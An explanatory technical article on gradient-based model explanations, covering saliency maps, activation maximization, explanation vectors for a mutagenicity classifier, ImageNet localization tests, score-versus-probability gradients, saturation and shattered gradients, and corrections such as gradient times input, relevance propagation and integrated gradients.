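# Saliency maps and activation maximization: gradient-based explanations of what a predictive model responds to

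## What is asked of the model, and the two gradient tools

Saliency maps and activation maximization are techniques for studying what a trained model responds to. Both use the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. A saliency map displays that derivative for one input, usually a photograph, as a heatmap in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the output most. Activation maximization starts from noise or a blank image and uses the derivative to alter the pixels step by step, increasing a chosen output or the activation of a chosen unit inside the model. The resulting image shows what that output or unit responds to strongly. Both techniques are usually applied to image classifiers, but neither requires images.

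Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced and named activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, a preprint published in a journal in 2010, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) introduced the idea of explaining a single prediction by its gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) extended both techniques to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) made the images that activation maximization synthesizes look much more like photographs by restricting the search to pictures that a separately trained image generator can produce.

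### From features to scores and probabilities

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the features of one case, and returns one or more numbers that determine the prediction.

An image classifier's features are pixel values. The classifier that Simonyan and colleagues studied had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the input of such a model as an array of height by width by colour channels. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side therefore has 150,528 features. A tabular classifier takes one row of a table as its input. Baehrens and colleagues trained one to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. Their table had 6,512 compounds and 142 columns, each column giving the number of times a particular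 molecular substructure occurs in a compound. They also used the classic table of 150 iris flowers, which has four columns for the length and width of the sepals and petals.

Derivatives are harder to compare across the columns of a table than across pixels, because pixels share one scale and columns usually don't. A derivative measures the change in the output *per unit* of the feature, so recording petal length in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its derivative ten times smaller without changing any predictions. Baehrens and colleagues rescaled every column by its mean and variance before training, which at least puts the columns on a common scale. Counts raise another problem, because no compound can contain an extra hundredth of an epoxide group. The derivative describes a change that no chemist could make, so it is useful only as a guide to what adding a whole group would do.

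Before a neural-network classifier reports probabilities, it computes a score for each class, also called a logit. The score $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ is an unnormalised number that can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score does not change them. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $P_1 = 1/(1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)})$.

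"The gradient of the output" is therefore ambiguous until one says which output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

so the derivative of a probability mixes in the scores of all the other classes. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises every class score by the same amount. That pixel may have a large derivative for the score and will have none at all for the probability. The probability's derivative also fades when the prediction is confident: with two classes it equals the derivative of the score difference times $P_1(1-P_1)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99.

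Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the class probability. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score instead, reasoning that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about activation maximization, also reports better-looking images from scores, but suggests that this may simply be because optimizing through the softmax is harder.

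### Units, layers and ReLU

A neural network computes its scores in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$. The network needs some nonlinearity because, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) shows, two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. The last layer, which produces the class scores, usually has no nonlinearity.

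A unit's activation is the value it takes for a given input. Erhan and colleagues use the term for the sum before the nonlinear function, while other writers often use it for the value after. Image models also contain convolutional layers, in which many units apply the same weights to different patches of the image. The units that share one set of weights form a channel.

A network with two features and two hidden units is small enough to work by hand. Let both features range from 0 to 2, and let

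$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad S = 3 - 3h_1 + h_2$$

The score rises with $x_1$ until $x_1$ reaches 1, and further increases in $x_1$ do nothing. It rises with $x_2$ over the whole range.

### The gradient with respect to the input

The gradient of the score at an input $x$ is the vector of its partial derivatives,

$$\nabla_x S = \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

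Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature increases and the others stay fixed. Its sign shows whether the score rises or falls, and its absolute value shows how fast. Together, the entries approximate the effect of any sufficiently small change $\delta$ to the input: $S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \nabla_x S \cdot \delta$.

Backpropagation computes this vector in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network and stores what each unit computed. The backward pass starts at the score and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, multiplying by each layer's weights. At each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the unit's sum was positive and by 0 otherwise.

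At $x = (0.5, 0.5)$, both sums in the small network are 0.5, so $h_1 = h_2 = 0.5$ and the score is 2. In the backward pass, the derivatives of the score with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $-3$ and $1$, and both ReLUs pass them back unchanged because their inputs are positive. Multiplying these derivatives by the weights, $-1$ from $x_1$ to $h_1$ and $1$ from $x_2$ to $h_2$, gives the gradient $(3, 1)$.

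At $x = (2, 0.5)$, the first sum is $-1$, so $h_1 = 0$ and the score is 3.5. In the backward pass, the inactive ReLU multiplies $-3$ by 0, and the gradient is $(0, 1)$.

Both calculations use the same weights, but the gradients differ because a gradient depends on the input as well as the model. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, almost every input lies inside a region where no ReLU switches on or off. The score is exactly linear within that region, so the gradient is constant there, but it can jump at the border. The gradient alone doesn't show how far the region extends, so it doesn't determine how small a "small change" has to be.

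Backpropagation also takes little compute. Simonyan and colleagues needed a single backward pass per map. Estimating the same derivatives by changing each feature slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the model would take 150,528 extra runs for a 224×224 colour image.

Training uses nearly the same computation. A training algorithm differentiates the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels, with respect to the weights. It treats the training examples as constants and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An explanation instead keeps the trained weights fixed and treats the input as the variable.

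A second difference is that the training gradient depends on the correct label, because the loss does, whereas the gradient of a score or an activation does not. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* blurs this difference at one point by describing the map as a gradient of the loss function, although the formula it then gives differentiates the class score.

Both techniques need a model with a usable derivative, which some classifiers lack. The k-nearest-neighbour method, for example, labels a case by a vote among the most similar training cases, so its output is flat almost everywhere, with jumps in between. To explain its predictions on the iris flower data, Baehrens and colleagues first had to fit a smooth substitute that reproduced its labels, and then differentiate that.

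### Three meanings of "what does the model respond to?"

We can ask three kinds of question about a model. For *sensitivity*, we ask which small changes to a given input would change the output. For *attribution*, we ask which features account for the output, compared with the output for a baseline input such as a black image. For a *preferred input*, we ask which of all possible inputs produce the highest value of a given unit or class score.

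For a linear model $S = w \cdot x + b$, the distinction hardly matters, because the weight vector $w$ is enough to answer all three questions. The gradient is $w$ at every input. Feature $i$ accounts for $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ of the difference from a baseline $x'$. Among inputs of a fixed length, the one with the highest score points in the direction of $w$. Erhan and colleagues make this last observation about units in a network's first layer, whose preferred input is proportional to their own weights. A linear example is therefore a natural way to introduce saliency maps, and Simonyan and colleagues use one. In a network with nonlinear layers, a single weight vector no longer answers all three questions.

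Even in the small network, sensitivity, attribution and the preferred input give different answers. At $x = (2, 0.5)$ the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so the score is sensitive only to $x_2$. But relative to a baseline of $(0, 0)$, where the score is 0, $x_1$ contributes 3 of the 3.5 points and $x_2$ contributes 0.5. Most of the score therefore comes from $x_1$, even though small changes to $x_1$ at this input don't affect the score. The score reaches its maximum of 5 at a different set of inputs, where $x_2 = 2$ and $x_1$ is anywhere between 1 and 2.

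Without further assumptions, input-gradient saliency measures only how sensitive the model's score is to changes in the input. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs little change to affect the score a lot, and they expect that such pixels will tend to lie on the object. That expectation is an empirical claim about image classifiers and does not follow from the definition of a derivative.

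Attribution needs methods that compare the input with a baseline. *Saliency Maps* makes the same distinction, separating methods that use only the gradient at the input from methods that divide the difference between two predictions among the features. Some methods in the second group also use gradients, collected along a path from the baseline to the input, so the two groups are easy to confuse from a heatmap alone.

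The result also depends on the baseline. In the small network, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ cuts the contribution of $x_1$ from 3 to 0, with the model and the input unchanged. Dividing the score between the features is uncontroversial in this network, because the score is a sum of one term in $x_1$ and one in $x_2$. When features interact, as pixels do in any real image classifier, the division also requires a rule for splitting their joint effect.

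Activation maximization searches for inputs that the model responds to most strongly. Unlike a saliency map, which describes the model around one given picture, it needs no particular picture, except perhaps as a starting point. The search needs a limit on the input. Without the ceiling of 2 on $x_2$, the small network's score would grow without bound, and Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the input vector for the same reason.

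Published terminology does little to keep these apart. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes the search for preferred inputs from "attribution", but it uses "attribution" for saliency maps of every kind, with or without a baseline. It also notes that some earlier papers used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

None of the three questions is about whether the model is right. Baehrens and colleagues write that their explanations concern the label the classifier gave and are "not related to the prediction error". Many saliency maps probably explain mistakes. Simonyan and colleagues' network ranked a wrong class first for 39.7% of its validation photographs, and they drew maps for the top-scoring class on randomly chosen test photographs. If the error rate was similar on the test photographs, about two in five maps made this way explain a wrong answer.

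Looking at the map may not reveal the error either. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus that a standard image network labels "eel" with 70% probability. One map for that prediction, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, mostly highlights the animal, as one would hope, even though the label is wrong.

Synthesized images have the same limit. Nguyen and colleagues produced an image that strongly activates a classifier's "lawn mower" output, and it contains grass. They reasonably take this as evidence that the output responds to grass as well as to the machine. Whether grass *should* count towards "lawn mower" depends on where the classifier will be used. Grass may be a helpful cue for sorting holiday photographs and a bad one for checking stock in a warehouse.

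## Input-gradient saliency: computation and first results

In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of a class probability and kept its signs. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of a class score and displayed its absolute values as an image. Baehrens and colleagues compared their gradients with chemical groups already known to cause mutations, while Simonyan and colleagues compared theirs with the known locations of objects in photographs.

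### The explanation vector

The usual tools of the time ranked features for a whole data set, and such a ranking can mislead about a single case. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has two features and a positive class filling a triangle. Feature selection over the whole data set correctly rates both features as equally important. But near either of the two sides parallel to an axis, the prediction depends almost entirely on one feature. Both features matter only along the slanted side and at the corners.

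For a classifier with two classes, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the positive class. The explanation vector at an input $x_0$ is the gradient of that probability:

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x = x_0}$$

A positive entry therefore means a small increase in the feature raises this probability. Because Baehrens and colleagues had rescaled their features, an entry of 0.2 means the probability rises at a rate of 0.2 per standard deviation of that feature. This is the slope at one point, so the probability may not rise by 0.2 if the feature increases by a full standard deviation.

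For more than two classes, they use the opposite orientation and differentiate the probability that the case does *not* belong to the class the classifier chose, $P(Y \neq g(x_0) \mid X = x)$, where $g(x_0)$ is the chosen class. A positive entry then means that increasing the feature makes the chosen class less likely. With two classes, this vector equals $-\eta$ if the classifier chose the positive class and $\eta$ if it chose the negative one, so the signs can't be interpreted without knowing which definition was used.

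The model in their main study was a Gaussian process classifier. It computes a score $f(x)$ from the similarity between $x$ and each training case, together with a variance $v(x)$ that grows with distance from the training data. The probability is

$$p(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+v(x)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gradient therefore has one part from the score and one from the variance. A feature can get a non-zero entry merely because changing it moves the input away from the training data, where the probability drifts towards 0.5. In one corner of the toy problem, the explanation vectors do point away from the triangle for this reason. Baehrens and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since the vectors there are too short to see on the plot and the largest entries lie elsewhere.

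They also warn that errors in the model affect its gradient. A single mislabelled point can distort the model around it, and this distortion changes the derivative more than it changes the prediction. As a remedy, they suggest averaging the gradients in a small box around the point of interest.

### A stand-in for classifiers that return only labels

Some classifiers that return a number rather than just a label also lack a usable derivative. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the period, returns a number that is not a probability and whose derivative can be misleading. With the similarity function that Baehrens and colleagues used, the SVM's output falls back towards zero outside the clusters of training data, so the derivative points the wrong way on the far side of a cluster.

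In both cases Baehrens and colleagues differentiate a smooth stand-in. They build it by placing a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ on every training point, a technique called a Parzen window. The estimated probability of class $c$ is then the share of the total bump height at $x$ that comes from points labelled $c$:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,g(x_i)=c} k_\sigma(x-x_i)}{\sum_i k_\sigma(x-x_i)}, \qquad k_\sigma(z) \propto e^{-\|z\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

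The labels $g(x_i)$ are those the original classifier assigns, correct or not. Baehrens and colleagues choose the $\sigma$ for which the stand-in disagrees with the original classifier least often.

The width can strongly affect the explanation even when the stand-in reproduces the classifier's labels perfectly. Take one feature and two training points, one at 0 with label A and one at 2 with label B. Whatever the width, the stand-in switches from A to B at 1, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. But at $x = 0.5$ the derivative of the probability of B is about 0.39 if $\sigma = 1$ and about 0.14 if $\sigma = 0.5$. At $x = -1$ it is about 0.035 for the wider bump and practically zero for the narrower one. In a two-dimensional example, Baehrens and colleagues found that the width that best matched an SVM gave vectors of zero length inside the class regions. A somewhat larger width gave useful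 directions there, but a much larger one gave some vectors that pointed the wrong way.

Conversely, with the width fixed, two classifiers that agree on every label get exactly the same explanation, however differently they compute their answers, because the stand-in explains only the pattern of labels.

On the iris data, they used this method to explain a nearest-neighbour classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from the two other species. The classifier made 4 mistakes on 50 test flowers, and the stand-in matched it with an error of 3%. The vectors gave most weight to petal length and width together, but they pointed in opposite directions for the two other species, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Averaging the vectors over all the flowers could have cancelled these effects and made petal size look unimportant.

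They also trained an SVM to tell handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. Its test error was 5%, and the stand-in disagreed with it on 2% of the test images. They then moved each digit in equal steps along its explanation vector, towards the other class. Many twos gained the strokes they needed to become eights. One "two" in the training set was really a dash included by mistake, and even there the vector showed which strokes to add and which to remove. Some eights never became twos, and the vectors were less distinct on the test images. Following the gradient to see where it leads is a more direct check than looking at the gradient alone, but the paper presents the results as pictures and doesn't report how often the label changed.

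### The mutagenicity study

The much larger chemical study used the table of 6,512 compounds and 142 substructure counts, with labels from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test of whether a substance causes mutations. Baehrens and colleagues trained the Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested it on the other 4,512. The area under the curve was 84%, meaning the model ranked a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time. The results held on ten further random splits of the data.

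"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" computed an explanation vector for each of the 4,512 test compounds, ranked the 142 features by their average entry across those vectors, and compared the ranking with a list of substructures from the chemical literature. Ten features on the list were toxicophores, groups known to cause mutations, and five were detoxicophores, which can make certain toxicophores harmless.

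Nine of the ten toxicophores ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the maximum possible of 140. A random ordering would give either group a mean rank of about 71.5 on average. Baehrens and colleagues conclude that a chemist without the list could have discovered these groups from the gradients.

The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Few compounds in the data contain it, and the random split left too few of them in the training set for the model to learn its effect. If that explains the low rank, the exception is evidence that the gradients reflect what the model learned, even where that differs from the chemistry. Training on more of these compounds and checking whether the rank improves would test this.

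Averaging hides another exception, this one for steroids, the family of compounds that includes many hormones. Epoxides, small rings containing an oxygen atom, generally make a molecule mutagenic. The gradient for the epoxide feature was positive in almost all the epoxide-containing compounds outside the steroid family, but just below zero in almost all the epoxide-containing steroids. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. The model had evidently learned this exception from the data, without an explicit rule for steroids.

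A linear model could not have represented this exception, because it gives epoxides the same weight in every compound. A global ranking of a nonlinear model's features would not have shown it either. To check that the difference was not due to chance, Baehrens and colleagues also compared random groups of compounds with the rest. The steroid gradients differed significantly from the others (p = 0.00 to two decimals), but those of the random groups did not (p = 0.12).

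Gradients for a second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, were also smaller in steroids than in other compounds, an effect for which the group knew of no earlier report in the pharmaceutical literature. This finding is weaker than the one for epoxides because the gradient of a probability also shrinks when the model is more confident. The smaller values could therefore reflect higher confidence for steroids and not a smaller effect of nitrosamine. Higher confidence can't explain the epoxide result, since those gradients changed sign.

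The agreement with chemistry supports two claims together, that the model had learned something close to the known chemistry and that averaged gradients can reveal it, but the evidence for the second is indirect. Ranking the 142 features by how often they occur in mutagenic compounds, without using the model, would probably also put many toxicophores near the top. The researchers could have tested the second claim more directly by adding a toxicophore to each compound's counts, rerunning the model and comparing the change in its prediction with the gradient. They write that adding toxicophores will raise the predicted probability, but they infer this from the gradients. For a rare substructure, adding one copy can change the count by many standard deviations, and a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

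### The image saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues worked with photographs, for which a list of 150,528 signed numbers is no explanation at all. Their procedure turns the gradient into a single grey-scale picture:

1. Choose a photograph $I_0$ and a class $c$. For their published maps they chose the class with the highest score.
2. Approximate the class score near $I_0$ by a linear function, the first-order Taylor expansion:

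$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

3. Compute $w$ with one backward pass. It has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel.
4. Take the absolute value of every entry, and give each pixel the largest value among its channels: $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over red, green and blue.
5. Repeat this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph and average the ten maps.

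The last step, averaging over ten crops, copies how such networks made predictions at the time. It probably also smooths the map.

The fourth step discards the most information. Suppose that the derivatives at one pixel are 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue. The map shows 0.7, the largest absolute value, and loses the fact that more green would *lower* the score. A bright pixel may therefore be one whose present colour counts against the class. A second pixel with derivatives of 0.6 in all three channels gets only 0.6, yet brightening all three by one small unit changes the score by 1.8 units, against −0.4 for the first pixel. The ranking of pixels thus depends on taking the maximum rather than, say, the sum, and the Taylor expansion does not dictate that choice.

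Dropping the sign is reasonable for photographs. A black dog on a white sofa and a white dog on a black sofa may need opposite changes to look more like dogs, and a viewer who wants to know *where* the model is sensitive doesn't need the direction. The sign was essential for the chemical data because it separated the toxic groups from the detoxifying ones.

### The localization test

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps in the 2013 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. For each photograph, a program had to name five classes and draw a box for each class. It succeeded if one of the five labels was correct and the box for that label overlapped the true box by more than 50%. The "top-5 error" therefore counts both wrong labels and misplaced boxes.

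To get a box around the object, the group used the saliency map as a starting point for colour-based segmentation, because the map often highlights only the most telling part of an object, such as an animal's head. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as examples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as examples of the background's. A standard algorithm, GraphCut, then divided the photograph into object and background. They kept the largest connected piece of the object and drew a box around it. They repeated this procedure for each of the top five classes.

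The error was 46.4%. The winner, New York University's OverFeat, had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on photographs with bounding boxes, while Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on class labels. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists only these two entries for the task. A better comparison may be the entry from Simonyan's group the previous year, which was trained with bounding boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

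Part of the 46.4% error comes from misclassification rather than from the maps. In the classification task, the same network's five guesses included the correct label for 82.3% of the test photographs and missed it for the other 17.7%. Only 53.6% had both a correct label and an acceptable box. When the label was correct, then, the map and the segmentation together located the object about 65% of the time.

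Other methods soon did better without training on bounding boxes. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation maps, which locate a class from the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of the input gradient, and reported an error of 37.1% on the challenge's test set. It also reported errors of 50.55% and 51.46% on the validation photographs for input gradients from two newer networks. The 46.4% error was measured on different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but better classifiers evidently did not localize better.

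The test shows that the gradient of a class score carries information about where the object is, even in a network that was never trained on locations, which was a striking result in 2013. It is much weaker evidence that the map shows what the network *relies on*. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes a classifier whose training photographs show snow only with polar bears. The classifier could reach perfect accuracy on that class by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. If it did, an accurate map would highlight the snow and fail the localization test, while a map that wrongly highlighted the bear would pass.

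A method can also find objects without using the class in question. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce saliency masks for a given class. When they always supplied the correct class during training, the network learned to ignore it and mask the dominant object in every picture. They had to supply a false class 30% of the time to prevent this. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, and Dabkowski and Gal report that even a fixed box in the centre does relatively well on ImageNet localization and beats two earlier methods.

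### Score or probability

A small example shows what difference the choice of output makes. Let a two-class model have the logit $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ and the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of $z$ is $(2, -1)$ everywhere. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times that:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $z$ | $p$ | Gradient of $z$ | Gradient of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.731 | (2, −1) | (0.39, −0.20) |
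| (3, 1) | 5 | 0.993 | (2, −1) | (0.013, −0.007) |

At each input, $x_1$ matters twice as much as $x_2$ and in the opposite direction, whether one differentiates the logit or the probability. A heatmap scaled to its own brightest point would therefore look the same for both outputs. The difference appears when one compares the inputs. The logit is equally sensitive at both, but the probability is about 30 times less sensitive at the second.

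This affects any average over many inputs. The mutagenicity ranking averaged gradients of probabilities, so compounds with predicted probabilities near 0.5 counted far more than those with probabilities near 0 or 1. Averaging score gradients might have ordered the features differently.

With three or more classes, the choice can also change the map of a single input. One can rearrange the derivative of the softmax as

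$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k\right)$$

Each term compares the chosen class with one rival, and the most likely rivals get the most weight. For example, a model might label a photograph "boxer" with probability 0.60, "bull mastiff" with 0.39 and "tabby cat" with 0.01. Suppose one feature, a dog-like muzzle, raises the scores of both dog breeds at a rate of 2 and does not affect the cat's. Another, the shape of the ears, raises the boxer's score at a rate of 1, lowers the mastiff's at the same rate and does not affect the cat's. The gradient of the boxer score is then 2 for the muzzle and 1 for the ears, while the gradient of the boxer probability is 0.012 for the muzzle and 0.47 for the ears. The muzzle is strong evidence for a boxer, but it barely changes the probability because it is equally strong evidence for a bull mastiff, the main rival.

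*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients with respect to a late layer's activations to produce a coarse heatmap. The paper describes the choice of output as still debated and favours the probability, because a map of the score can also highlight objects of other classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise found that starting the backward pass from the probability gives a contrastive explanation, showing why the model chose this class over others. Its tests, which removed or blurred parts of the image, showed a clear connection between these explanations and the model's accuracy.

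Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give two more arguments for using the probability instead of the score. First, a score map can highlight a feature that raises every class score equally and so has no effect on the prediction. Second, when the model's answer is correct, the gradient of the usual training loss is $-\nabla P_c / P_c$. The probability of the correct class is therefore enough to determine a feature's whole effect on the loss, whereas working from the scores would require the gradients of all of them.

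The fading in the table counts against using the probability. Lerma and Lucas accept that methods prone to vanishing gradients, including Grad-CAM, may do better with scores. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, which gave almost the same Grad-CAM maps as the probability itself. This follows because the two gradients at a single input differ only by the factor $1/P_c$. The log-odds, $\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$, would be more useful here. Its gradient is $\nabla P_c$ divided by $P_c(1-P_c)$, which keeps the comparison with the rival classes and removes the fading. In the boxer example, this gradient is 0.05 for the muzzle and about 1.98 for the ears.

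Simonyan and colleagues used class scores when synthesizing class images because a probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall. For a saliency map, this is a reason to prefer scores only if one wants to leave out the other classes. Experiments haven't settled which output is better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that class activation methods tended to do better with probabilities. The results of plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two outputs, though scores gave them stronger localization. The score is the output to differentiate when asking what would raise the evidence for a boxer, but explaining why the model chose "boxer" over "bull mastiff" requires the probability or the log-odds.

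## Saturated and noisy gradients, and the methods that correct for them

Even a correctly computed input gradient can be a poor guide to the features a prediction depends on. It can be zero for features that matter a great deal, and it can change so abruptly between neighbouring inputs that its value at any one of them means little.

### Saturation

Take a model with two features and the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

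At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1 and the gradient is $(0, 0)$, because the output doesn't change until the sum falls from 2 to below 1. Yet the output depends on the features, since it would be 0 if both were 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small ReLU network with this behaviour and point out that removing one feature at a time doesn't reveal this dependence either. With $x_1$ set to 0, $x_2$ alone keeps the output at 1, and vice versa, so the dependence shows only when both features are changed.

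Saturation also affects units other than ReLUs. Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, control their memory with sigmoid gates. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) observe in *Not Just A Black Box* that the derivative of such a gate is close to zero when its input is very high or very low, even though that input can be very significant.

Baehrens and colleagues had already described a related case. Their example has three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other, so that only the horizontal coordinate matters. At the centre of the middle cluster the probability of its class is at a maximum, and the gradient is zero. They proposed using the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, which determines what happens near a point where the first derivatives vanish. For a short step $\varepsilon$,

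$$P(Y \neq g \mid x_0 + \varepsilon) - P(Y \neq g \mid x_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is the class the model chose. Among steps of equal length, the change is largest along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. In the example this is the horizontal direction. The eigenvector has no orientation, which is reasonable here, because moving left and moving right both lead out of the class.

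The remedy fails where the probability is flat, because the second derivatives are zero there too. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge this, and the wider Parzen window described earlier helps only for points not too far from a class border. The Hessian is useless for the score of a ReLU network, because the score is linear around almost every input and its second derivatives are therefore zero there, including at $(1, 1)$ in the example above.

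### Gradients that jump

The same piecewise linearity makes gradients noisy, because the gradient can jump at every border between linear regions. The unit $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ has a derivative of 0 at $x = 9.99$ and 1 at $x = 10.01$, although its output differs by only 0.01. A deep network can have a huge number of these borders.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly the gradient changes with the input. They built networks with a single input feature and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, gave them random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise.

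They explain this by counting paths. The derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output that pass only through active units. The calculation assumes that each input activates half the units in every layer and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. The share of the first input's active paths that are also active for the second then halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore $1/2^L$ for $L$ layers, or about 0.001 for ten. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. With a standard rescaling of the activations, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the theory predicts 0.1 for a typical pair of inputs at 100 layers.

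All of this concerns networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Their result explains why deep ReLU networks are prone to jumping gradients, but it doesn't measure how severe the problem is in a trained classifier. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tested a trained image classifier on a photograph, adding noise in steps too small for a person to see. The classifier labelled every version correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel swung sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the gradient. Because the example covers only one pixel in one picture, it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

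Smilkov and colleagues concede another possible explanation for the speckled look of many saliency maps, which is that the scattered bright pixels really are central to the network's decision. The two explanations are compatible, since a gradient can be accurate at one image but useless as a summary of how the network responds to nearby images.

### Gradient times input, and relevance propagation

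The simplest correction multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The product has the same units as the score, so recording petal length in millimetres instead of centimetres no longer changes it. In a linear model without a constant term, the products add up to the score. For other models, Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the feature were set to zero.

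Multiplying the gradient by the input makes zero the baseline, whether or not the user intended one. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the ball can never appear on the map. They also warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even if the gradient has none there, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

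Gradient times input fixes neither problem. At $(1, 1)$ it gives $(0, 0)$, because the derivatives are still zero. For the unit $\text{ReLU}(x-10)$ it makes the jump worse. As $x$ passes 10, the attribution jumps from 0 to just over 10, while the output is barely above zero. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the attributions sum to the output only if the bias receives −10.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks like a different approach. It starts with the score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give one common rule as

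$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\; r_k$$

where $a_j$ is a unit's activation, $w_{jk}$ is its weight into unit $k$ of the next layer, $r$ is the relevance, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that absorbs some relevance where the contributions are weak or contradictory. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network this rule reduces to gradient times input, provided that $\epsilon$ is zero and the denominators include the biases. Each denominator is then the activation of a unit in the next layer, and it cancels. This version of LRP therefore also gives zero at $(1, 1)$. DeepLIFT, the method that the same group developed, propagates differences between the activations for the input and those for a baseline, and it gives 0.5 to each feature.

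### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, kept the ordinary gradient but evaluated it at many inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each entry by the distance that its feature travelled:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

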